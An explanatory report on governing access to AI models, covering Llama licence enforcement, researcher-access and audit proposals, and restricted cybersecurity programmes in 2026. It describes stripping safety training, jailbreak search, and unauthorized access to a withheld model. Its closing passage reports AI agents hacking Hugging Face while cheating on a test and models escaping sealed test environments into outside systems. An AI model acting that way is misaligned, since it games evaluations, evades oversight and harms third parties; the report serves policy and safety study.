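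Meta relied on copyright against everyone else. On 20 March 2023, a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice about one repository, llama-dl. The contractor said that most of the copies other users had made of it also seemed to infringe Meta's rights, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. Meta made similar requests to Hugging Face. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero, a Hugging Face staff member, asked Meta and the owner of one page to explain their positions in public.

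If the other side contests a takedown, GitHub restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. To keep the material offline, Meta would have had to sue and persuade a court that copyright covers model weights. An opponent could argue that it does not, because a computer calculates the weights from data and no person writes them.

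The notices also did not affect copies on people's own machines, and those copies were becoming easier to use. Mondaq reports that developers got the largest LLaMA to run on a single high-end Nvidia chip and a smaller one on a MacBook. Stanford researchers made a variant, Alpaca, that could run on a phone. The licence probably still discouraged established companies from selling products built on LLaMA, because such companies are easy to sue, but it did little to restrain anonymous hobbyists.

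### Banned uses and the duty to pass terms on

With Llama 2, released later in 2023, Meta stopped limiting its models to approved researchers and relied on a public licence that nobody at a university or company has to sign. Under Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, using the model counts as agreeing to the policy.

Open-weight licences limit the purposes a model can be used for by listing banned uses and allowing everything else, whereas a data access contract allows only one project. The Llama 4 use policy, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, bans uses such as spam, fake reviews, impersonation without consent and passing off the model's output as human work. It also denies users based in the EU rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

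Other developers have similar rules. The OpenRAIL licences, for example, ban uses such as surveillance or spreading misinformation. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) found that only 0.54% of Hugging Face's model repositories used an OpenRAIL licence in September 2022. By April 2025, about 115,000 of the site's 1.6 million models, or 7%, had some kind of AI-specific licence, according to figures in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025).

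Open-weight licences generally let recipients pass the files on as long as the terms go with them, whereas most of the data access contracts described earlier forbid recipients from sharing the data. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who shares them, or models derived from them, to include a copy of the agreement. Meta requires people who distribute Llama 3.2 to keep a copyright notice with it.

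Suppose a company retrains Gemma to answer medical questions and publishes the result, and a start-up builds an app on it. Google's restrictions apply to the start-up only if the company included them in its own licence. If the company instead used the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, the start-up may never learn that Google banned anything. NHS England had the same difficulty with Oxford's sub-licensees, but it could ask Oxford who they were.

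The termination clause is strict on paper. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, notes that Meta may end the Llama 3 licence for any breach, after which the user must delete the model. The licence does not specify whether the user first gets time to correct the breach, whereas NHS Digital's agreement with Dundee allowed for this. Gorwa and Veale point out that the Llama 2 licence also ends if the user sues over infringement of their own rights. Older licences had similar clauses about patents, which few people hold. Llama 2's clause extends to copyright, so writers who use the model would lose their licence if they sued Meta, and many writers could plausibly claim that a language model has infringed their copyright.

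### Whom a developer could audit

Even if a licence included an audit right, the developer could not audit most copies because it would not know who had them. NHS England's auditors could sample UK Biobank's recipients from a list, but nobody has a complete list of who holds a model that people have copied between websites, renamed and retrained. An auditor would also have little evidence to start from, because a model on a private computer need not send its developer any record of what it does, and an investigator can rarely tell from a spam email which model wrote it.

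Developers can find out more about large commercial users. Meta released the open-weight model Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model. Meta could write an audit right into that agreement. It could then audit cloud companies, which have offices and accounts to inspect, but not a fraudster or a foreign army.

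### Llama and China's military

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Reuters, November 2024) reported that institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built a tool on Llama for possible military use. The evidence was a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's main research body. The researchers had added their own parameters to a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and called the result ChatBIT.

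Meta's public policy director, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". That policy may not have covered the model in question. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, the Ghanaian Times version of the story, says the team used Llama 2, while other versions refer only to Llama. If the team used the original LLaMA, the relevant terms were those of the 2023 research licence, which the team may never have accepted.

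Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* argues that Meta's policy for Llama "has no teeth", because the company cannot take the weights back. By contrast, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can ban a customer who misuses a model on their servers. Transformer adds that Llama's technical protections are just as easy to escape. By one estimate, removing the safety training from Llama 2 costs $200, and people can also download a version with it already removed.

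Meta learned of ChatBIT after its developers published a paper, much as NIH learned of Bryan Pesta's research. A military laboratory that wanted to keep its use of Llama secret could choose not to publish.

A few days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it would let the US military use its models. RSIS (2025), a research institute in Singapore, describes this as a change of policy for US government agencies. The announcement is some evidence that the ban had an effect. American agencies and their suppliers have lawyers who read licences, and if they had been ignoring the ban, Meta would have had less reason to lift it. The ban had therefore probably restrained the American military more than the Chinese one.

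Distinguishing between users may become harder. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang of Meta expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this. Meta could not reliably tell whether one of those developers worked for the PLA.

### How often licence terms survive

Jewitt and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada traced what happens to licence terms when programmers use a model. They chose about 9,100 popular models on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for projects that mentioned them. Because a project can mention a model without using it, they analysed the code and kept only the projects that loaded one, about 136,000 in total. They identified each project's licence with scanning software and compared it with the model's.

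One study classified 35.5% of the links between a model and an application as licence violations. Where the model had an AI-specific licence, only 0.4% of the applications had a licence of the same type, and most of the others had a permissive one.

The result depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences conflict. Jewitt and colleagues also tried the rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool and those from an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues.

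| Link | Jewitt and colleagues' rules | EU rules | Jiang and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The EU rules were designed for ordinary software and mostly miss the AI-specific terms, but the Canadian team's rules may be too strict. About 85% of the violations the team found between models and applications involved an AI-specific licence followed by a permissive one, and without these the violation rate would be about 5%. Many programs fetch the model's weights from Hugging Face, where the original licence is displayed, instead of including them. A programmer who puts the MIT licence on such a program is licensing their own code and may not have broken Meta's terms.

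People who retrain a model and publish the new weights have a much weaker excuse, because they are distributing a derivative of the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tended to loosen here too. When a derived model's licence differed from the original's, it had usually changed from a restrictive licence, such as Gemma's or Llama's, to a permissive one or one that requires users to share their own changes. Some of these changes might breach the original agreement, and they mislead the next user about which terms apply.

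Many users of released models don't meet even the easiest licence terms. Permissive licences require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice with the files. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8% of models labelled as permissive lacked the licence text, so many publishers had not supplied the document they expected others to pass on. When models did include both the text and the notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used them kept the notice. About 74% of the applications had both for their own code, which suggests that programmers know how to meet such terms but don't think of models as needing them.

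All these studies measure licensing paperwork, so nobody can calculate from them how often people use models for banned purposes. A programmer who leaves out Llama's notice may never write spam with the model, and a fraudster could copy the notice perfectly. But the figures suggest that many users of derived models never see the bans, so the bans cannot influence them.

### Enforcement, and what a licence can still do

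Licence disputes in 2026 involved large companies as well as hobbyists. *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) describes how the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 in March to more than a million daily users without saying that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that nobody had sued over this by the end of that month. It also says the Japanese company Rakuten deleted the MIT licence file from a model it had built on DeepSeek V3, and faced a public backlash.

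By May 2026, Meta had sent a legal notice to Heretic, a free software project that removes trained refusals from models. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's own statement, reports that Heretic removed all its Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled. The summary does not state whether Meta relied on the licence, copyright or something else. Heretic also set up a copy of its code on a German site and began work on ways to keep its models available if a hosting company removed them.

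Supporters of use restrictions can fairly claim that such notices have some effect. A model removed from the main websites is harder to find, and many casual users will choose another. Platforms can also rely on licences. Gorwa and Veale describe a takedown in which Hugging Face's staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence. A careful company can learn from a licence what the developer considers unacceptable, and its lawyers then have a reason to object when a colleague proposes it. The Cursor and Rakuten cases count against this argument, because both companies had reputations to protect but still neglected simple duties. But they were caught, and the embarrassment may have led other companies to check their own compliance.

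The better argument for open weights is their usefulness to researchers, not enforcement. Within weeks of the LLaMA leak, people Meta had never approved had worked out how to run the model on ordinary computers. Under the EU's system for non-public platform data, by contrast, no researcher had received any data after nearly eleven months. A scientist with the weights can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, and can publish criticism of the developer without risking their access. Some companies also have a commercial interest in open weights. ZURB's *The AI Legal Bill Is Coming Due* reports that Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia signed an open letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models.

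The strength of this argument depends on what the model can do. The freedom to study LLaMA in 2023 came with some extra spam and fraud. One malicious user could do far more damage with a much more capable model, and the developer could not withdraw the weights afterwards. Meta seems to accept this, since it released Muse Spark Open but withheld the weights of its more advanced model, Muse Wonder. Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

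## Proposals for conditional researcher access to powerful AI models

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and still let outsiders use the model by sending it questions. Since 2022, researchers have published several proposals for how this could work for scientists who want to study a powerful model closely. The proposals differ on how much of the model an outsider should see and who should decide.

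### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the general approach. At the time, developers were debating which research to publish and which to keep secret. Toby Shevlane, of the University of Oxford, thought this choice was too narrow, because a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use without a copy. He gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers worried that it would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the code that turns its calculations into words. People could use the chatbot only if they found substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot.

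Under structured access, the developer lets people use the model but keeps the information behind it. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from the training data, or it could simply turn away applicants who plan to use it for diagnosis. Modification controls stop users from retraining the model to escape the use controls. They are hard to enforce on a downloaded copy but much easier to enforce when the model runs on the developer's own server.

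Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that approved users reached through an API. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as picking out keywords, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could also watch what users did and block anyone who broke the rules. These controls gave OpenAI much the same powers as the operator of a secure research environment.

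One objection is that developers would then decide who may study them. Shevlane replies that governments could regulate access, for example by requiring developers to let outside researchers run a minimum set of tests. He also suggests a central platform, a "GitHub for structured access", which would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who gets what access. He adds that publishing the weights would not share power as widely as people assume. People would be free to use the model but would have no say in how others use it, and police forces or large employers might gain more from it than ordinary people.

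That last point is a reasonable argument against open weights, but it doesn't help a researcher a developer has turned away. Only an outside decision-maker would help, and Shevlane leaves open who would set one up.

### What researchers need to see

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access researchers need in practice. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used models the researchers could access internally. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, and ten relied on open models. The sample leans towards companies because the search began with the publications of five AI organisations. But the interviews also suggest that access shapes research, since seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said it could decide whether they did a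 project at all.

The table adapts Bucknall and Trager's list of the kinds of access and adds a possible task for each.

| Access | What the researcher can do | Possible task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Send questions and read the answers | Request help with many different cyberattacks and count how often the model provides it |
| Output probabilities | See how likely each possible next word was | Measure how close the model came to a dangerous answer it did not give |
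| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Test whether a few harmful examples undo its safety training |
| Internal activations | See the numbers the model computes while processing a question | Check whether they reveal the user's political views, which could lead the model to pander to them |
| Full weights on the developer's premises | Run any test and alter any part of the model | Use the weights to search automatically for inputs that make the model fail |
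| Training data and documentation | Read what went into the model and how the developer built it | Look for child abuse images in the training data |

Interviewees said that prompts were enough for much of the research on what models can do, but that research on how models work internally needed almost every other kind of access. Documentation mattered for both kinds of research. One researcher published an explanation of a model's odd behaviour that assumed the developer had trained the model with human feedback, and later learned that it had not. Preventing this mistake required a brief statement from the developer rather than more prompts.

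Bucknall and Trager therefore recommend a research API that gives more sensitive access to researchers who have earned more trust. These researchers might sign confidentiality agreements and show that their security is adequate. They would still receive only the minimum access their project requires, much as NHS England's staff narrow a request to certain fields and years. A board independent of the company's research could weigh each project's benefits against its risks.

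Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that confidentiality may prevent researchers from properly publishing a result that makes sense only if readers know a secret detail about the model's training. They also want developers to keep old versions available, because researchers cannot repeat an experiment on a withdrawn model.

### Whether prompts are enough for an audit

An audit has to support a stronger conclusion than most research, because other people will rely on it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send prompts cannot support such a conclusion. They call this "black-box" access, and compare auditing with it to judging software without reading its code. At the time, the known voluntary audits of leading private models had relied mainly on black-box access.

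Their central argument is that an auditor who can only read a model's answers may prove that it can fail, but can't prove that it won't, because the auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. The auditor could pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers. If they match, the chatbot may still pander on questions the auditor didn't ask. With access to the model's activations, the auditor could train a simple program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program can't do better than chance, the chatbot is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's views. This is better evidence than matching answers, although a more complex program might still succeed where the simple one failed.

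Access to the weights also makes it easier to find failures. An auditor who has them can use software to calculate which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running such software on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. An auditor with the closed model's weights could search it directly. The auditor could also fine-tune the model to see what someone who stole the weights could do with it, since fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a language model's safety training.

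*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for auditing with prompts because they work on any kind of model, show how the system behaves in practice and carry less risk than deeper access. But it treats prompts as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so it conflicts less with proposals for deeper access than it appears to. Prompts may be enough to test whether a recruitment tool penalizes women, but they are much less adequate for testing a claim that nobody could get a model to help with a weapon.

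Developers object to deeper access mainly because somebody might steal or misuse the model. A leak could expose a company's trade secrets and give criminals a copy of the model without safeguards. Bucknall and Trager point out that even ordinary answers carry some risk, because a rival can use them to train a cheaper imitation.

Casper and colleagues propose safeguards from other fields. The developer could run an auditor's tests through an interface that doesn't give the auditor access to the weights. For tests that need more access, it could host the auditor in a secure room on its premises, as nuclear facilities host international inspectors. Contracts could add confidentiality duties and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues also argue that a company's own staff may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, since AI companies regularly hire from one another.

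Comparing auditors with staff works well for know-how but less well for the weights, because the risk from auditors adds to the risk from employees. The interface is also difficult to design, because some combinations of internal numbers would let an auditor work out the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure in which the developer can object to a particular request and someone else rules on it.

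By 2026, the debate was mostly about the conditions for access. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, supports secure outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves its members room to decide when that is. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends time limits on access and a matrix that matches each kind of access to its security risks. But RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that about 40 experts who met at the think tank's Brussels office had no common definition of access or of adequate safeguards.

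### Safe harbours for researchers

Many researchers study models through ordinary customer accounts, which they risk losing because testing often breaks the terms of service. Testing whether a chatbot will write hate speech, for example, means asking it for hate speech, which is usually forbidden. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, say they knew of researchers suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withhold most details to protect identities, but describe an artist who lost several Midjourney accounts after showing that its image generator had a plagiarism problem.

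Proposals for safe harbours call for two commitments from companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research and waives any terms that would forbid it. Under a technical safe harbour, the company makes reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, restores any it suspends wrongly, and does not restrict a study because the results might hurt its interests.

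In return, researchers test only the systems the policy covers and report flaws promptly. They keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period after reporting it, usually 90 days, and do not release them if that would break the law. They must not harm users or disrupt the service. If they come across someone else's personal data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for traditional security research in 2024, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider that unacceptable. Under the legal safe harbour they propose, a researcher could defend the work in court. They also want an appeal process for suspended accounts, with published criteria and a deadline, and ideally with independent reviewers.

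Alternatively, universities, public bodies or non-profits could approve researchers in advance. Each institution would get its own login keys and answer for any misuse of them. This resembles a sub-licence under which NHS England relied on Oxford to supervise other organisations, but Oxford failed to audit them. A developer would be in a better position than NHS England, because it could see how each partner used its keys.

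Longpre and colleagues argue that their plan would not help malicious users, who would lose its protection as soon as anyone examined their conduct. This argument is persuasive for research on bias or copyright, where a bad actor gains little from a few extra days of access. It is less persuasive for requests that could help someone make a weapon, because the model would answer before anyone examined the user's conduct. Approval in advance seems safer for those requests, even though it is slower and excludes people without a suitable institution.

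The legal protection is also limited because a company can waive its own claims but can't prevent a criminal prosecution. Asking an image generator for illegal pictures, for example, may be a crime whatever the company has promised. A safe harbour also doesn't give researchers access to the model's internals.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues found the new wording ambiguous. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also called for safe harbours, along with fast-track appeals for researchers. Speed matters because a student with a three-month project can't wait two months for an account. Mozilla also asked policymakers to create an access programme run through an independent mediator.

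### Grading how much an audit has checked

An AI company can say that outsiders have tested its models whether it let them prompt a model for a week or gave them months of access to staff and records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this difference. The costs in the table are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
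|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months of prompts and output probabilities, with some safeguards switched off | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Several months with some model internals, company records and staff interviews | Secret models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years with full access to every model and continuous monitoring | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
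| 4 | Permanent checks by independent teams, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended Level 1 as a minimum for developers of frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They did not think Levels 3 and 4 were technically feasible yet. At Level 1, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, as PwC apparently did at Facebook. At Level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model being examined is the one customers use.

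An audit certificate would name the model version and safety settings it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower level after an important change. This is a sensible response to a weakness of the US defence scheme, in which a certificate could last three years while the contractor changed its systems. But nobody has agreed on how big a change must be to count as important. If every small update required a new review, there would soon be too few auditors.

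The proposed contract resembles a data access contract in many ways. It sets out what auditors may examine, how they may use and store the information, and when the company may restrict or revoke access. Auditors are liable for breaches, and an independent mediator quickly settles disputes about access. Auditors might work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Brundage and colleagues also describe a trial of secure hardware meant to protect both the model and the tests. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have so far tried it only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

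NHS England audits the universities that receive its data, whereas here the auditor receives information from the company it audits. A termination clause that protects patients when NHS England uses it could therefore let an AI company get rid of an awkward auditor. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Such a conclusion would hurt a company whose customers, insurers or regulators read the audit, but a company that doesn't depend on a good report could ignore it.

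Brundage and colleagues also worry about who pays auditors. They cite AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluators, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client. An auditor's fee should not depend on the findings, but the hope of being hired again can still bias an auditor, a problem that also arose with the private assessors in the US defence scheme. Other industries treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. There are so few frontier AI companies that one client could easily supply more than that share of a specialist auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues want to move towards payment from other sources, and propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

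In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the EU, issued guidance on outside evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

Even a very good audit would not replace research by other scientists, because an auditor works through a list of questions for a client. A sociologist with a different question would still need separate access to the model. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by recommending targeted safe harbours that cover good-faith safety research as well as audits.

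### Managed access to biological models

AI tools that predict the structure of proteins or design new ones could speed up work on medicines, but could also make it easier to engineer a dangerous pathogen. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiers of access based on each tool's risk. Only validated users could access the tools that add to the danger. NTI, the security non-profit that published the paper, says the paper drew on interviews with more than 20 experts.

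The tiers still needed defining, and a month after the paper came out, NTI's Jaime Yassif wrote that the organisation would next set clear risk levels and help build a platform to demonstrate the idea. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans a similar system for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a shared platform for researchers, health officials and vaccine manufacturers. The system's tiers would cover data as well as AI tools.

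*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filters work badly in biology. A chatbot can refuse a question that names a nerve agent, but a protein design tool may produce a sequence unlike any known toxin, and nobody can reliably predict from the sequence what the protein will do. The paper therefore proposes three tiers of checks on users instead of requests. These are modelled on the "know your customer" rules against money laundering, which require banks to establish who their customers are and look out for unusual transactions.

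These schemes borrow more from the vetting clauses of data access contracts than from any others. Vetting should exclude many people with no plausible reason to use a dangerous tool. But Bryan Pesta was a tenured professor when he misused NIH's data, and the people suspected of selling UK Biobank's records had reportedly borrowed colleagues' logins. Identity checks would have cleared Pesta and the colleagues. Monitoring what researchers do once they have access, as banks monitor customers' accounts, may therefore be more valuable than checking identities, provided that someone can tell an odd request from original research.

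Vetting is also pointless if people can get an equivalent tool elsewhere. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, discusses the NTI framework alongside an article in *Science* on governing biological data. The two approaches depend on each other, because if the data needed to build a dangerous model is freely available, a determined group could train its own and avoid vetting.

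### Which contract clauses the proposals copy

The four most detailed proposals use different parts of a data access contract.

| Clause | Shevlane | Bucknall and Trager | Longpre and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Developer or outside body screens users | More access for more trusted researchers | By a partner such as a university, or only after a dispute | Accreditation and checks for conflicts of interest |
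| Purpose limit | Allowed and banned uses | Minimum access for one project | Good-faith research on flaws | Permitted uses set by contract |
| Check on the recipient's security | None | Researchers show they have safeguards | None | Secure premises or monitored devices |
| Termination | Developer blocks rule-breakers | Not specified | Protection ends if the researcher breaks the rules | Conditions set by contract |
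| Appeal | None | None specified | Yes, ideally to independent reviewers | Independent mediation |

None of the four proposals relies much on deletion certificates, because the weights normally stay with the developer. But users do receive the model's answers, and someone who collects enough of them can train an imitation of the model. Shevlane suggests a quota on queries. Like the limit on file sizes that UK Biobank considered for exports, this is crude, and it could also block honest studies. Researchers told Bucknall and Trager that a sound evaluation can require so many answers that some universities can't afford to pay for them.

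An appeal clause is what data access contracts most often lack and what AI researchers most need. AI companies, like social media platforms, have a conflict of interest because the research is about their own products. Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would give researchers the strongest position on paper, but companies would have to adopt it voluntarily. They concede that companies could also choose only a few partners and exclude their critics.

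An independent gatekeeper would therefore need some power over the developer as well as the right to approve access. The EU's regulators have that power over the largest platforms, but their first year had produced no data for researchers by mid-September 2026. Whoever ran Shevlane's central platform or Bucknall and Trager's board would also have to judge technical requests against a company's security claims. They would need engineers who understand the models, but most such engineers work for the companies or, as Brundage and colleagues note of many experts in the field, own shares in them.

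## Restricted access to frontier models in 2026

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reserved some of their most capable AI tools for organisations they had approved themselves, without the independent gatekeeper that some academic proposals had called for. The restrictions mostly concern cybersecurity, because a model that can find flaws in software can help the owner repair them or help a criminal break in.

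Most recipients use these tools to protect computer systems. Outsiders who want to examine the models themselves have mainly worked as evaluators under separate agreements. Much of the argument over those agreements has been about what the evaluators may publish.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's models normally refuse many requests that could help an attacker. Approved users of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, also called Daybreak, are refused less often. The programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware or deciding which flaws to fix first. Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models and allows work that resembles a real attack, such as breaking into a system with the owner's permission to show that it is possible.

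In November 2026, only Red users could get GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models, with fewer refusals, while Blue users got it with the standard safeguards. Individuals can apply for Blue, but OpenAI accepts applications for Red only from businesses and other large organisations. An independent security researcher who passes every identity check therefore still cannot apply for the less restricted Astra.

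Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid account, prove their identity and own a physical security key, a small device used to log in. OpenAI switches off password login for them, so knowing a colleague's password is not enough to get in. It gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to meet these conditions.

Organisations describe their security work on a form, and their representative goes through a government ID check. OpenAI tells them in its onboarding guide to expect an email from Persona, an identity verification company. After approval, the extra functions stay off until the account's owner enables them for particular staff or projects. GPT-6 Cyber, one of the specialised models, requires separate approval and works only from network addresses on an approved list. OpenAI also verifies the customer's security setup for this model, but doesn't explain how in its overview.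 The check could be anything from a technical test to a review of the customer's own answers.

As of August 2026, OpenAI's public *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* has several of the usual clauses of a data access contract. The customer may use the programme only for authorised defensive security work, and may give access only to its own staff who need it. It may not share or sell access without OpenAI's written consent. If it suspects misuse of a login, it must tell OpenAI immediately, whereas London's secure data environment allows recipients 48 hours to report an incident. The customer also warrants that its application is accurate. This is self-attestation, but OpenAI can ask for more evidence before or after approval.

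OpenAI has far more freedom to end access than most of the data holders described earlier. It can suspend or terminate a customer "in its sole discretion", without a refund, to protect its services or its business. The addendum gives the customer no time to correct a breach and no route of appeal. Immediate suspension makes sense if someone is attacking a hospital's network, but OpenAI could still hear an appeal afterwards. The clause is arguably broad enough to use against a customer whose research embarrassed the company, which was the worry when Facebook disabled the New York researchers' accounts.

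The customer must also cover any damages OpenAI owes to others because someone used the customer's logins in breach of the addendum, and the normal limits on the customer's liability don't apply. The addendum contains no audit right and no period for keeping logs, though a customer's main services agreement may address either.

### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its programme for cyber defenders on 2 September 2026. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that the programme has more than 650 partners. Google gives priority to governments, operators of essential services such as healthcare and energy, and technology companies whose software many others rely on. Partners get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model that finds and repairs software flaws.

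Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the main conditions. The table compares them with OpenAI's.

| Term | OpenAI's Daybreak | Google's Fairwind |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals for Blue; organisations for both tiers | Organisations, through their Google Cloud account team |
| Check on the applicant | Government ID, business details and intended use | Background check on security history and ethical record |
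| Security conditions | Hardware key for individuals; stricter setup for GPT-6 Cyber | Separate login for each user, with protection against phishing |
| Permitted purposes | Authorised defensive security work | Defensive work and academic research |
| Passing access on | Only with written consent | Banned |
| Records of use | Approval does not stop OpenAI from storing prompts and answers; no period stated | Partner must track its employees' access and use |
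| Grounds for ending access | OpenAI's sole discretion | None in the main description |
| Appeal | None in the addendum | None in the main description |

Google summarises its terms on this page without reproducing the contract, so a prospective partner can learn less about its own position than from OpenAI's addendum. Google's stated purpose limit is wider because it includes academic research, but partners may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. A university's IT security office would fit that description much more easily than a computer scientist who wants to study how the model behaves.

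### What a developer can see and stop

Because these models stay on the developers' own servers, OpenAI and Google can log every request and cut off a customer at once, which Meta cannot do with downloaded copies of Llama. Suppose a security firm with Daybreak Red access asks a model to find a way into a hospital's payroll system. OpenAI could close the firm's account within minutes, but that would not remove any attack code the model had already written. OpenAI also could not tell from the request whether the hospital had hired the firm, and would need to see their contract to find out. NHS England's auditors had a similar problem with the platform's logs at Leeds.

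OpenAI offers some customers "Zero Data Retention", under which it does not store their prompts and answers. Daybreak approval does not include this, but a customer may have it separately. A customer that combines it with GPT-6 Cyber must set up Private Safety Processing, presumably so that OpenAI can still check for misuse. Google requires partners to track their own employees, which could help to identify who misused an account if the partner keeps honest records and hands them over.

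### How outsiders reportedly reached Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to The Next Web, the company withheld the model from general release because it could attack computer systems. Anthropic gave access to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and had added another 150 organisations by early June (Fortune (2026)).

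A handful of users in a private online forum may have gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced and used it regularly since, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with a guess about the model's online location, based on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

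All the published accounts rely on Bloomberg, which cited documents and one person familiar with the matter. Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

If Bloomberg is right, the group used the model for two weeks and still had access when the story appeared on 21 April. Anthropic either had not noticed or had not yet found how to shut the group out. Until it had done both, its power to revoke access immediately was of little use, as was UK Biobank's before the anonymous tip.

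Anthropic's vetting of banks and technology companies also could not have stopped this group, because it got in through a supplier. A developer therefore needs to apply its access conditions to every contractor who can reach the model, including those who are not supposed to use it. It should also assume that outsiders will learn the model's location, and check each user's permission when they connect.

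### When the model leaves the test

People misused what they had received in the incidents at UK Biobank and NIH, but an AI model can cause harm even when its recipient follows the rules. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes two cases from 2026. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and then entered the real systems of outside organisations.

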